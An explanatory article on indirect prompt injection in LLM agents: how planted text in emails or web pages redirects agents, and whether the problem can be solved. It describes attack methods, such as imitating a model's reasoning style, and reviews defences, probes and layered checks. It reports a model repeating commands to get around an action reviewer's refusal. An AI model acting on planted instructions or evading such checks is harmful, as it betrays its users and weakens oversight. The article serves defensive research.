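# Indirect prompt injection in LLM agents: the evidence on resistance and the dispute over whether it can be solved

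## What indirect prompt injection is and what calling it unsolvable could mean

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) with tools that let it read outside material, such as web pages, emails or code, and take actions such as sending a message, editing a file or buying something. The attacker plants text where the agent will probably read it, worded to make the agent do something its user never asked for. This requires no access to the agent itself.

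Security researchers have known about the underlying flaw since 2022, but nobody has found a complete fix. People disagree about whether one is possible, and their disagreement is hard to follow because those who call the problem unsolvable do not all mean the same thing.

### How an agent comes to obey a stranger

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent by four abilities: it takes in material from its surroundings, keeps track of its state over many turns, makes plans, and changes its surroundings through tools. Agents do this in a loop. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex passes the user's input to the model, which produces either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool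 and what to do with it. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces another reply or tool call.

The model's input on each pass matters for security. OpenAI explains that in Codex, the prompt for a new turn contains the conversation so far, including earlier messages and tool calls. The model therefore receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents the agent has fetched and its own earlier output as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. It computes what comes next from that whole sequence.

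Suppose an assistant manages someone's mail and calendar, and the user asks it to summarise the latest email from a supplier. The model produces a call to the mail tool, and the software fetches the email and adds its text to the model's input. Most of the email is about a delivery date, but one sentence is a request addressed to the assistant to book a phone call with the supplier on Thursday.

The model then generates more text. If that text is a summary, perhaps with a note that the supplier would like to talk, there is no problem. If it is a call to the calendar tool, the software books the appointment, because the request is well-formed and includes no record of whose idea it was. The user may not notice until Thursday that the supplier has steered the assistant.

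The same route can do more harm than an unwanted phone call, and an attacker only has to send an email to try it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists goals an attacker might have with an assistant like this one: extracting confidential information from the mailbox, sending messages in the user's name, or deleting or hiding mail the user needed to see.

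Telling the model to ignore requests it finds inside emails helps, but models do not follow this rule every time. Developers also mark each stretch of text with a role tag, a label that shows whether it came from the developer, the user, a tool or the model, but models do not reliably follow these tags either. The rule is also sometimes wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an ordinary use in which a user tells the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender requests. The sender's words should then affect what the assistant does, so a rule based only on where text came from gives the wrong result.

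Searching incoming text for suspicious phrases does not help much either. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now look less like crude commands to the model and more like social engineering, which uses a plausible story to deceive its target.

### Where the terms come from

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that text submitted for translation could make OpenAI's GPT-3 model abandon the translation and do something else. The company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).

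Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on websites that build database commands by pasting a visitor's text into a template. A visitor who types a database command may get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

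Some security specialists now dislike comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that people who know SQL injection will expect the same kind of fix. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. David C argues that a language model has no such boundary to enforce because it only predicts the next token.

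Goodside's demonstration was a direct injection, because the attacker was the person typing. A few months later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) named the indirect form. The researchers pointed out that earlier work had assumed the user was the attacker. When an application fetches documents for the user, anyone who can put text in those documents can also give the model instructions. The researchers listed web pages, emails and code repositories as routes, and showed that such attacks worked on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on test applications they built. They compared letting a model process retrieved text to letting a computer run a stranger's code.

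Some cases fall between direct and indirect injection because the user submits text that a third party wrote. Greshake and colleagues mention users who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot without noticing the instructions included in it.

A jailbreak, by contrast, is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, for instance by giving out dangerous information. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this "prompt injection". By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text.

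These terms are not used consistently. The security firm Pillar Security notes that two standard catalogues of AI threats, from OWASP and MITRE, list jailbreaking under prompt injection, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one term for both direct and indirect injection. The mail assistant is a good reason to distinguish the direct and indirect forms. It has the same access as its user, so, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe, the user has nothing to gain by attacking it. A stranger has plenty to gain, so a test in which the user plays the attacker is weak evidence about how the assistant will handle incoming mail.

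### The lethal trifecta

How much damage an injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let a stranger steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The mail assistant meets all three by default, because the mailbox is private, strangers write to it, and the assistant can send mail. Even an agent that can't send mail may be able to leak data through a web request, an image loaded from an outside server, or a link that the user clicks.

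Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination altogether, and the history of the problem partly supports this advice. He listed 14 products in which researchers had reported this kind of data theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. Such a fix stops a misled model from sending the data out, but the model remains as easy to mislead as before.

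The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison himself has pointed out. An agent that can't send anything out can still delete files, and the unwanted phone call in the example required neither private data nor a way to send it out.

### Success rates and permission modes

A model can respond differently to the same input, so the same planted text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate varies widely with the attacks chosen and the system tested, including its permission mode, the setting that determines which actions an agent may take without asking its user.

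According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the agent in manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews those actions instead of the user and sorts them into safe and unsafe. Codex calls its counterpart Auto-review. An unrestricted mode (bypassPermissions in Claude Code, Full Access in Codex) skips approval checks. If the mail assistant had the same settings, then in manual mode it would ask the user before adding the supplier's phone call to the calendar, and in auto mode the classifier would review that action. In unrestricted mode, the assistant would add the call without a check.

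### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that prompt injection is unsolvable may be making any of these claims:

1. No language model can be immune to every injection.
2. No training or checking can make successful injections rare enough for serious use.
3. No useful system that contains a language model can be secured against injection.

"Secured" in claim (3) means a worst-case guarantee that no attack of a defined kind can succeed, whatever the attacker writes, so a low measured attack success rate would not be enough.

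Claim (1) is the most modest. It concerns only the model, and it holds even if the only injections that work are rare and contrived. Claim (3) is much stronger. If (1) is false, (3) is false too, because anyone with an immune model could build a secure system around it. But (1) could be true without (2) or (3), so even a good argument for (1) does not settle either of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports figures that bear on claim (2). Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each against recent Claude models. An average of 0.09% of the attempts succeeded in unrestricted mode, and none of the 720 succeeded in auto mode. The models were evidently not immune, as (1) predicts. But if the rate outside the test were also 0.09%, about one attempt in 1,100 would succeed. That may well be rare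 enough for a coding agent whose work a colleague checks before anyone uses it. If so, (2) is false even though (1) is true.

For an agent that runs a company's payroll, the same rate might be far too high. "Serious use" implies a threshold, so people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about (2). In one such case, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which was similar to the one above, and try to extract a secret from it. Some 6,000 attempts all failed. Willison took this as a sign that training had made injections much harder to carry out. He still advised against any deployment in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

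Claim (3) can be false even if claim (1) is true in its most extreme form, where any planted text fools the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. In a naive design, one model reads all the files and also holds the tools, so a malicious file can make it collect other documents and email them to the attacker. In the safer design, a separate copy of the model reads each file. That copy has no tools and can only answer yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. An attacker who fools it can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, which they could also have done by supplying a real one, but they cannot steal the other files this way.

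The argument over (3) is mostly about what "useful" means. An invoice finder is useful, but it does far less than an assistant that will take on any job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees as long as they depend on the current kind of language model. So they come close to accepting (3) for general-purpose agents, but they reject it for agents with a narrow task.

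Most of the well-known verdicts are versions of (1). Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI wrote this about ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent that it had launched two months earlier, so it presumably did not also believe (2) or (3). David C thinks that injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and spends much of his post on how to make it less likely and less harmful. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model, which amounts to accepting (2) for some uses. An essay that Willison (2025) quoted in October 2025 called the problem possibly unsolvable "in today's LLMs", which does not rule out solving it with a different architecture.

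The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, came closest to (3) when he wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". This describes the systems of August 2025. It follows from (3), but it would also be true if a secure system were possible but nobody had built one yet.

Claims of success need the same care. After Anthropic published its auto mode results, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company should have titled the article "defeating the lethal trifecta", according to Willison. The results count against (2), at least for the kinds of attack tested, but not against (1). Anthropic acknowledges in the article that auto mode relies on classifiers and so does not eliminate the risk.

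## The case that language models cannot separate instructions from data

The argument that no language model can be immune to prompt injection starts with a comparison to SQL injection, an attack on databases that troubled websites for well over a decade. David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, puts the attack's peak at around 2010. It is now rare because programmers found a fix that works whatever the attacker types. People who doubt that prompt injection will go the same way argue that this fix relies on the database keeping instructions separate from data, which a language model does not do.

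### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

A shop's website might have a box for looking up orders by surname. If the site's code pastes the surname into an SQL command, the database parses the whole string, using the grammar of SQL to determine which parts are commands and which are values. Nothing in the string shows that part of it was typed by a visitor to the site.

With a parameterised query, the database parses the command while the slot for the surname is still empty, which fixes what the command will do. It then compares the surname with the names in its table, without ever parsing it.

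David C points out that programmers fix several other old flaws in the same way. One of his examples is a feature of ARM processors that tags memory by purpose and enforces the separation.

A language model has no parsing step that separates instructions from data. It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which in an ordinary model doesn't depend on where the token came from. "Thursday" gets the same embedding in a supplier's email as in the user's request. The model then passes the embeddings through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it, so the numbers used to pick the next token can reflect anything in the input. Role tags are part of that input. Training can give them a strong influence on the output, but no step in the calculation stops a sentence in an email from influencing it too.

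Developers could not simply add such a step, because the email is supposed to influence what the assistant writes. The shop's database only has to compare a surname with other surnames, but an assistant that summarises emails has to write something different for each one. If the supplier asks for a phone call, a good summary mentions the request. The developer wants that request to affect what the assistant writes but not what it does, and the model produces both through the same calculation.

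This is why David C has limited hopes for the usual defences, such as detecting injections, training models to put instructions ahead of anything in the data, and marking the data so that it stands out. He sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The mail assistant fits the description, since it can read the whole mailbox and the supplier cannot. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they cannot repair this flaw in a language model.

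### Boundaries that an attacker can copy

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2025) argue that each attempt to build a boundary between instructions and data gives attackers something new to exploit. Attackers can write their own versions of the markers that developers put around untrusted text, and they can claim a higher rank if the model is trained to rank instructions by source. Adding a separate model, in their view, doubles the number of targets. They say these weaknesses all arise because language models process sequences of tokens and "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges".

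Ariel Fogel gave the same diagnosis at a security conference in June 2026. He works at Pillar Security and contributes to OWASP, a project that publishes widely used lists of software risks. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports him as saying that models take in the developer's prompt, the user's query and retrieved material as a single sequence, with no reliable way to enforce different privileges for each.

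Some of Schneier and Raghavan's examples are more convincing than others. A separate model can leave attackers with less to gain, as in the invoice finder that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, where the copy of the model that reads the files has no tools. The example about markers is only partly right, because developers usually represent role tags with reserved tokens, which are special entries in the model's vocabulary. An attacker controls only the characters in a document, which the developer's software converts into tokens. That software can convert an imitation tag into ordinary word fragments, so that the model receives no reserved tokens from the document.

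*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this conversion on four families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). The researchers kept the text of each attack the same and changed only its conversion into tokens. On three of the families, preventing imitation tags from becoming reserved tokens cut the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the cut was only 8 points, but it grew to 50 when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning. This defense is incomplete, because an attacker who searched for substitute markers found some on three of the four families. Some developers also lack the defense, because in 33 of the 67 tokenizer configurations that the researchers found among popular chat models, the standard option for this conversion does not cover the tokens that mark tool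 output.

Software can therefore largely prevent attackers from using real tags, and the models in this study responded strongly to real tags. The harder case is when the tag is real and correct, but the text inside it sounds as if someone else wrote it.

### What a role probe measures

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, is the fullest study of this case. A model can resist a planted command in two ways. It may represent the command as tool output, which has no authority regardless of its content, or it may match the command to attacks from its training. The first kind of resistance would carry over to new attacks, but the second fails once an attacker finds an unfamiliar wording. Researchers cannot tell which kind a model is using from its output alone, so Ye and colleagues examined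 the model's internals.

The researchers' role probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations for one token and gives a probability for each of five roles: the developer's system prompt, the user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. To train the probes, they wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags in turn. Because the wording stayed the same, a probe could learn only the difference that the tag makes. A probe trained on real conversations might instead have learned that users tend to ask questions.

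They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. One probe estimated the probability that a piece of text was reasoning. With the correct tags in place, its estimates averaged 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers, as expected. The average for the reasoning was still 83% when they removed every tag, and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags. In that last case, the estimated probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2%.

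In a second test, closer to indirect injection, Ye and colleagues placed the user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, where they would be if they had come from a web page. In all four models they probed, the messages still had a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output. They conclude that these models do not keep "tagged as user text" apart from "sounds like user text". Both shift the model's internal state in the same direction, and style has the larger effect.

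### From confusion to successful attacks

If that is right, an attacker should gain most by imitating the role whose text models follow most readily. Ye and colleagues argued that this role is the model's own private reasoning, because reasoning is useful only if the model acts on its conclusions. They tested text written in the style of such reasoning on six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5.

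The first test was a jailbreak, with the user as the attacker, and used a standard set of 313 harmful requests. The requests succeeded 0% to 4% of the time without the imitation reasoning and about 60% of the time on average with it. With the imitation reasoning, the success rate was more than 80% on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models.

For an agent that reads strangers' text, the second test matters more than the usually quoted 60% figure. In this test, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page in which the researchers had planted a command to send the file away. Across 100 pages, the command alone succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding imitation reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

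Two further tests suggest that the added text worked more because of its style than its argument. When the researchers replaced the justifications in the jailbreak test with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt, the success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When they kept the argument but rewrote it without the stylistic habits of the target model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. The probe readings also fell. The original imitations had scored 79% as reasoning on average, higher than the models' genuine reasoning at 68%, while the rewritten versions scored 29%.

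The researchers could also tell in advance which attacks were likely to work. They sorted 626 jailbreak attempts by the probe's score for the planted text, taken before the model had generated anything. In the lowest-scoring group, 9% of attempts succeeded, compared with 90% in the highest. They did the same with 1,000 indirect injection attempts, which presented the same kind of command in 212 different ways. The success rate rose from 2% where the command scored lowest as user text to 70% where it scored highest.

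This is the best evidence so far that the lack of a boundary between instructions and data does practical harm. David C's argument shows that nothing in a model's design forces it to follow its role tags, but models could still learn to follow them. The models that Ye and colleagues examined had not learned to do so.

### Whether every model must confuse roles

The case for extending this finding from these six models to all models is much weaker. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025 and the gpt-oss and GPT-5 models in August 2025, so all were well over a year old by December 2026. The attack also worked on three models from other developers, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2, with success rates of 74% to 92%. But Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a companion article, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), that the leading closed models can now mostly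 withstand it.

They suspect that the newer models improved by learning to distrust reasoning that does not sound like their own, rather than through role perception. They see this as another memorised pattern, with the drawback that the model must then treat its genuine reasoning with suspicion too. A model that learned to distrust every request to upload a file would have the same problem, since some of those requests come from the user. Their explanation may well be right, but they could run their probes only on open-weight models of between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so it remains a guess for the closed models.

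Ye and colleagues overstate what the probes show when they write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal numbers. The probes learned to recognise tags on neutral text, so the tags must leave a trace, and a simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. Zhan and colleagues' results also show that a reserved token can greatly change what a model does. It is safer to conclude that these models use the tag as one clue among several, and that style often outweighs it.

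The experiments also do not fully establish that role confusion causes the attacks to succeed. Removing the style of a model's reasoning might also remove phrases that the model has learned to associate with permission, which would make the attacks less successful even if role perception played no part. The indirect injection test is stronger evidence, because attack success was linked to the probe score even among presentations that claimed the same role. But in both tests, the researchers changed the wording and found that the score and the outcome changed together. They did not change the score while keeping the wording fixed.

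Even if style outweighs tags, training can apparently shift the balance, at least a little. Zhan and colleagues compared several models before and after instruction-following training, and in every pair the trained model had the stronger preference for real tags over imitations. Nobody knows how far this can go. Ye and colleagues predict an endless game of whack-a-mole "unless LLMs achieve genuine role perception", but they do not rule out better separation through design and training, which they list as an open research question.

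### "Might", "may never" and "impossible"

Press coverage can easily omit this condition. MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, published in July 2026, opens its account of the study by reporting that the researchers believe full security is impossible. Further down, Ye himself is more careful, seeing "a real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable".

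In their January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan called prompt injection "an unsolvable problem". But in the next paragraph they wrote "We honestly don't know" about whether anyone can build a model immune to these attacks if it takes trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel.

| Speaker | Date | Verdict | What it applies to |
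|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Raghavan | October 2025 | "might be unsolvable" | Today's language models |
| David C | December 2025 | "may never be totally mitigated" | Current models, compared with SQL injection |
| Schneier and Raghavan | January 2026 | "unsolvable", but "we honestly don't know" | Models with one channel for commands and data |
| Fogel, quoted by Poireault | June 2026 | "unresolved problem" | Until models and the software running them can enforce privileges |
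| Ye, quoted by MIT Technology Review | July 2026 | "a real probability" that it is unsolvable | Language models |
| MIT Technology Review, summarising the study | July 2026 | "impossible" to secure fully | Language models |

Fogel's statement is about the present and is hard to dispute. "Might", "may never", "a real probability" and OpenAI's "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" are hedged forecasts. A claim of impossibility needs a proof, and the role-confusion study does not contain one. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers one, but only for models in which instructions and data share one set of embeddings and nothing in the architecture keeps them apart.

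### Architectures that record where each token came from

Most of these verdicts therefore depend on how current models work. The software around an agent can usually identify the source of each piece of text, but an ordinary model receives that information only as tags in the text. A different architecture could attach it to every token. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several ideas of this kind and says the difficulty is making such labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

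*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, an earlier paper by Zverev and other colleagues, proposes a way to measure how well a model makes this separation. The test adds an unrelated instruction to a task, once among the task's instructions and once in the data the model has to work on. A model scores high if it carries out the added instruction in the first case but not in the second. None of the models tested separated instructions from data reliably, and neither better prompts nor fine-tuning solved the problem.

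In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) then changed the architecture so that the same token has different embeddings in instructions and in data. A token in an instruction keeps its normal embedding. For a token in data, the software rotates the embedding by a fixed 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). The rotation adds nothing for the model to learn at that stage, and it preserves the relations between words because every data token turns in the same way. An attacker's text cannot undo the rotation, because the software applies it according to where the text came from. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

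They tried this on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than in versions of the same models that marked data with special tokens and a prompt. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. In one experiment, the researchers gave only the injected words the embeddings of instructions, and the model carried out the injections almost twice as often. This experiment changed the internal mark without changing the wording, so it provides a kind of evidence that the role-confusion study lacks.

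ASIDE shows that a mechanism for marking tokens can exist. This is consistent with Schneier and Raghavan's sentence, which is about today's models. But ASIDE does not show that the mechanism is good enough, because attack success remained well above zero and the researchers tested only single exchanges, whereas an agent works through many steps.

Its successor, from a team that includes some of the ASIDE researchers, does better on both counts. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) modifies attention instead of embeddings. Each layer divides attention among dozens of units called heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much the head draws on that token. The software labels tokens as trusted, untrusted or part of the template that structures the conversation. Each head has learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply its weights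 according to these labels. The head then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to the user's request and to an instruction injected through an email. If the gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.5 and 0.05. After rescaling, the user's request gets about 91% of the head's attention. Another head that picks out facts can leave its gates open, so the model can still read the email. For Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, training has to set only 46,080 gate values.

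Shilov and colleagues tested the gates against adaptive attackers, which revise their attacks after seeing how the target responds. They trained another language model to act as the attacker. The table gives the highest success rate any of these attackers reached. The comparison is SecAlign, a leading defence that relies on fine-tuning alone.

| Model | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
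|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The same method reached 36% against GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer commercial OpenAI model without gates, so the small open-weight model with gates did better on this test. The gates also reduced ordinary performance only slightly. With ASIDE, however, the GPT-OSS model completed only 10% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a standard agent benchmark, because it often failed to produce usable tool calls.

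The low success rates may somewhat overstate how well the gates work. This kind of attacker learns from its successes, and the one trained against the gated GPT-OSS model had few to learn from, because only 3.2% of its training attempts succeeded. In a separate test, attackers with full access to the model's internal numbers reached a 50% success rate against both the gated model and the versions without gates, but they needed about three times as much computing power against the gated model.

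The gates therefore separate instructions from data less completely than a parameterised query does. A database never parses the surname, but a gated model still processes the email, which influences the result, though less than it would without the gates. If every head closed its gates completely, the model could not summarise the email. The labels also record only where a token entered the system. In the usual setup, Shilov and colleagues count everything the model writes as trusted, including its summary of an untrusted email. Schneier and Raghavan had warned in 2025 that a summary of a conversation can carry an injection.

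Even perfect labels would not settle every case. A user may, for example, want an agent to answer an email with whatever the sender requests. Shilov and colleagues limit their claim to material meant purely as data, such as a web page to summarise. A web page can also influence an agent without giving it any instruction. Ye and colleagues suspect that an enthusiastic product description could sway an agent's recommendation through its tone alone, though they know of almost no research on this.

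## The case that training and layered checks can make attacks rare

Companies that sell agents have to defend their current models, even if a better architecture comes later. Many treat injection as a risk they can reduce but not eliminate. If they can reduce it far enough for serious use, claim (2) is false even if no model is immune.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) states this view clearly. The company expects that finding attacks early and patching quickly will make them harder and more expensive, and it hopes that people will eventually trust the agent as they would a capable colleague who knows about security. It concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the nature of the problem makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging".

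Whether training and layered checks can make attacks rare depends on what each defence can catch and on whether an attack that gets past one is likely to get past the others too.

### Training the model

AI companies train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first and the user's second, while text from a tool has no authority of its own. The model trains on conversations in which these sources conflict and is rewarded for following the higher-ranking one. This works very well against users who try to override the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.99% of such attempts.

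Planted text is harder to resist than direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model of the previous generation. About 0.05% of direct attacks on it succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. A model can rank an instruction correctly only if it identifies where the instruction came from, and Ye and colleagues found that open-weight models often rely on the text's style instead. Planted text also need not contradict other instructions. If the user asks for a summary of the supplier's email, a planted instruction to book a phone call does not conflict with that request, so training on conflicting instructions may not help much.

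Adversarial training deals with planted text more directly. Developers attack the model, then train it on the attacks that worked. For Atlas, OpenAI trained a language model to play the attacker, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to success. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains new versions of the browser agent on the attacks that currently work, so that the agent learns to ignore them and keep to the user's task.

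OpenAI found that its attacker came up with strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. In one case, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. After an update, the agent caught this injection and asked the user how to proceed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read the agent's private reasoning, which the company does not publish.

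But this kind of training can only cover attacks that somebody finds. It also has to leave the agent willing to act on legitimate requests, including some that arrive by email. Fixing one failure is little evidence that others are fixed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

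OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red in training GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Checking what comes in and what goes out

Trained models still fail sometimes, so developers add checks around them. One such check screens incoming material before the agent acts on it. Anthropic's prompt injection probes, for example, inspect the result of each tool call and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction.

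Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a test of how much the probes help. Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. With the models' reasoning turned on, the probes cut Shade's success rate from 7.03% to 2.09% against the older Claude Opus 4.8, and from 0.56% to 0.18% against Opus 5.

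Like any search for suspicious text, a selective screen will miss some planted requests that sound ordinary. A screen that flagged every request would be useless because a typical inbox is full of legitimate ones.

Developers can also check actions before they run, as Anthropic does with the classifier in auto mode. The classifier only has to detect the harmful action, not the trick that led to it, so it can stop an attack that nobody has thought of yet. It is much less useful if the harmful action looks normal, such as booking a call with a supplier, which the user might well have asked for. And if an attack only distorts the summary that the agent writes for its user, there is no harmful tool call to block.

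A check on actions also works better if the agent accepts a refusal. OpenAI tested how its models behave just after Auto-review refuses an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra did not try in any run.

Asking the user for approval is another check, but it may depend on the model it is supposed to restrain. OpenAI's agents have a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask, for example before a purchase. Planted text that misleads the model could therefore also lead it to skip the confirmation. The policy did reduce accidents in workplace tests built around ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, cutting unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, though only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

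### When layers multiply protection

Suppose planted text fools a model on 4% of attempts, the screen misses 10% of attacks, and the action check misses 10% of harmful actions. If these failures are independent, the rate of successful attacks is 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500. But if the screen and the action check miss every attack that fools the model, the rate stays at 4%.

The general formula, in which the vertical bar means "given that", is:

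P(attack succeeds) = P(model fooled) × P(screen misses | model fooled) × P(action check misses | both have failed)

How often attacks get past every layer depends on how often the screen misses the attacks that would have fooled the model. That rate could be much higher than the screen's overall miss rate. A crude command in an email will probably fail at every layer, but a polite request from a supplier might pass them all, because the same ordinary tone that misleads the model also makes the text look harmless to the screen and the action look normal to the classifier.

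In July, Anthropic said that its probes work on incoming data and its action classifier on outgoing actions "so that the two layers fail independently". Working at different points makes independent failure more plausible but does not establish it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has figures that allow a rough check on whether the probes and the model fail independently. The figures come from a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The last column below is the rate with probes divided by the rate without them.

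| Model, with reasoning on | Success without probes | Success with probes | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The probes removed four fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only one fifth of those on Sonnet 5, which had resisted best without them. If the probes failed independently of the model, the last column would be about the same in every row, and applying Opus 5's 20% to Sonnet 5 would give a success rate of 3.9%, a quarter of the real one. The most likely explanation is that attacks good enough to get past Sonnet 5 were mostly good enough to get past the probes. But this is not conclusive, because the probes may also work differently with different models.

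The action classifier may add further protection. In Anthropic's September browser test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never in auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier. The testers had developed these attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7, and replayed them against Fable 5.1.

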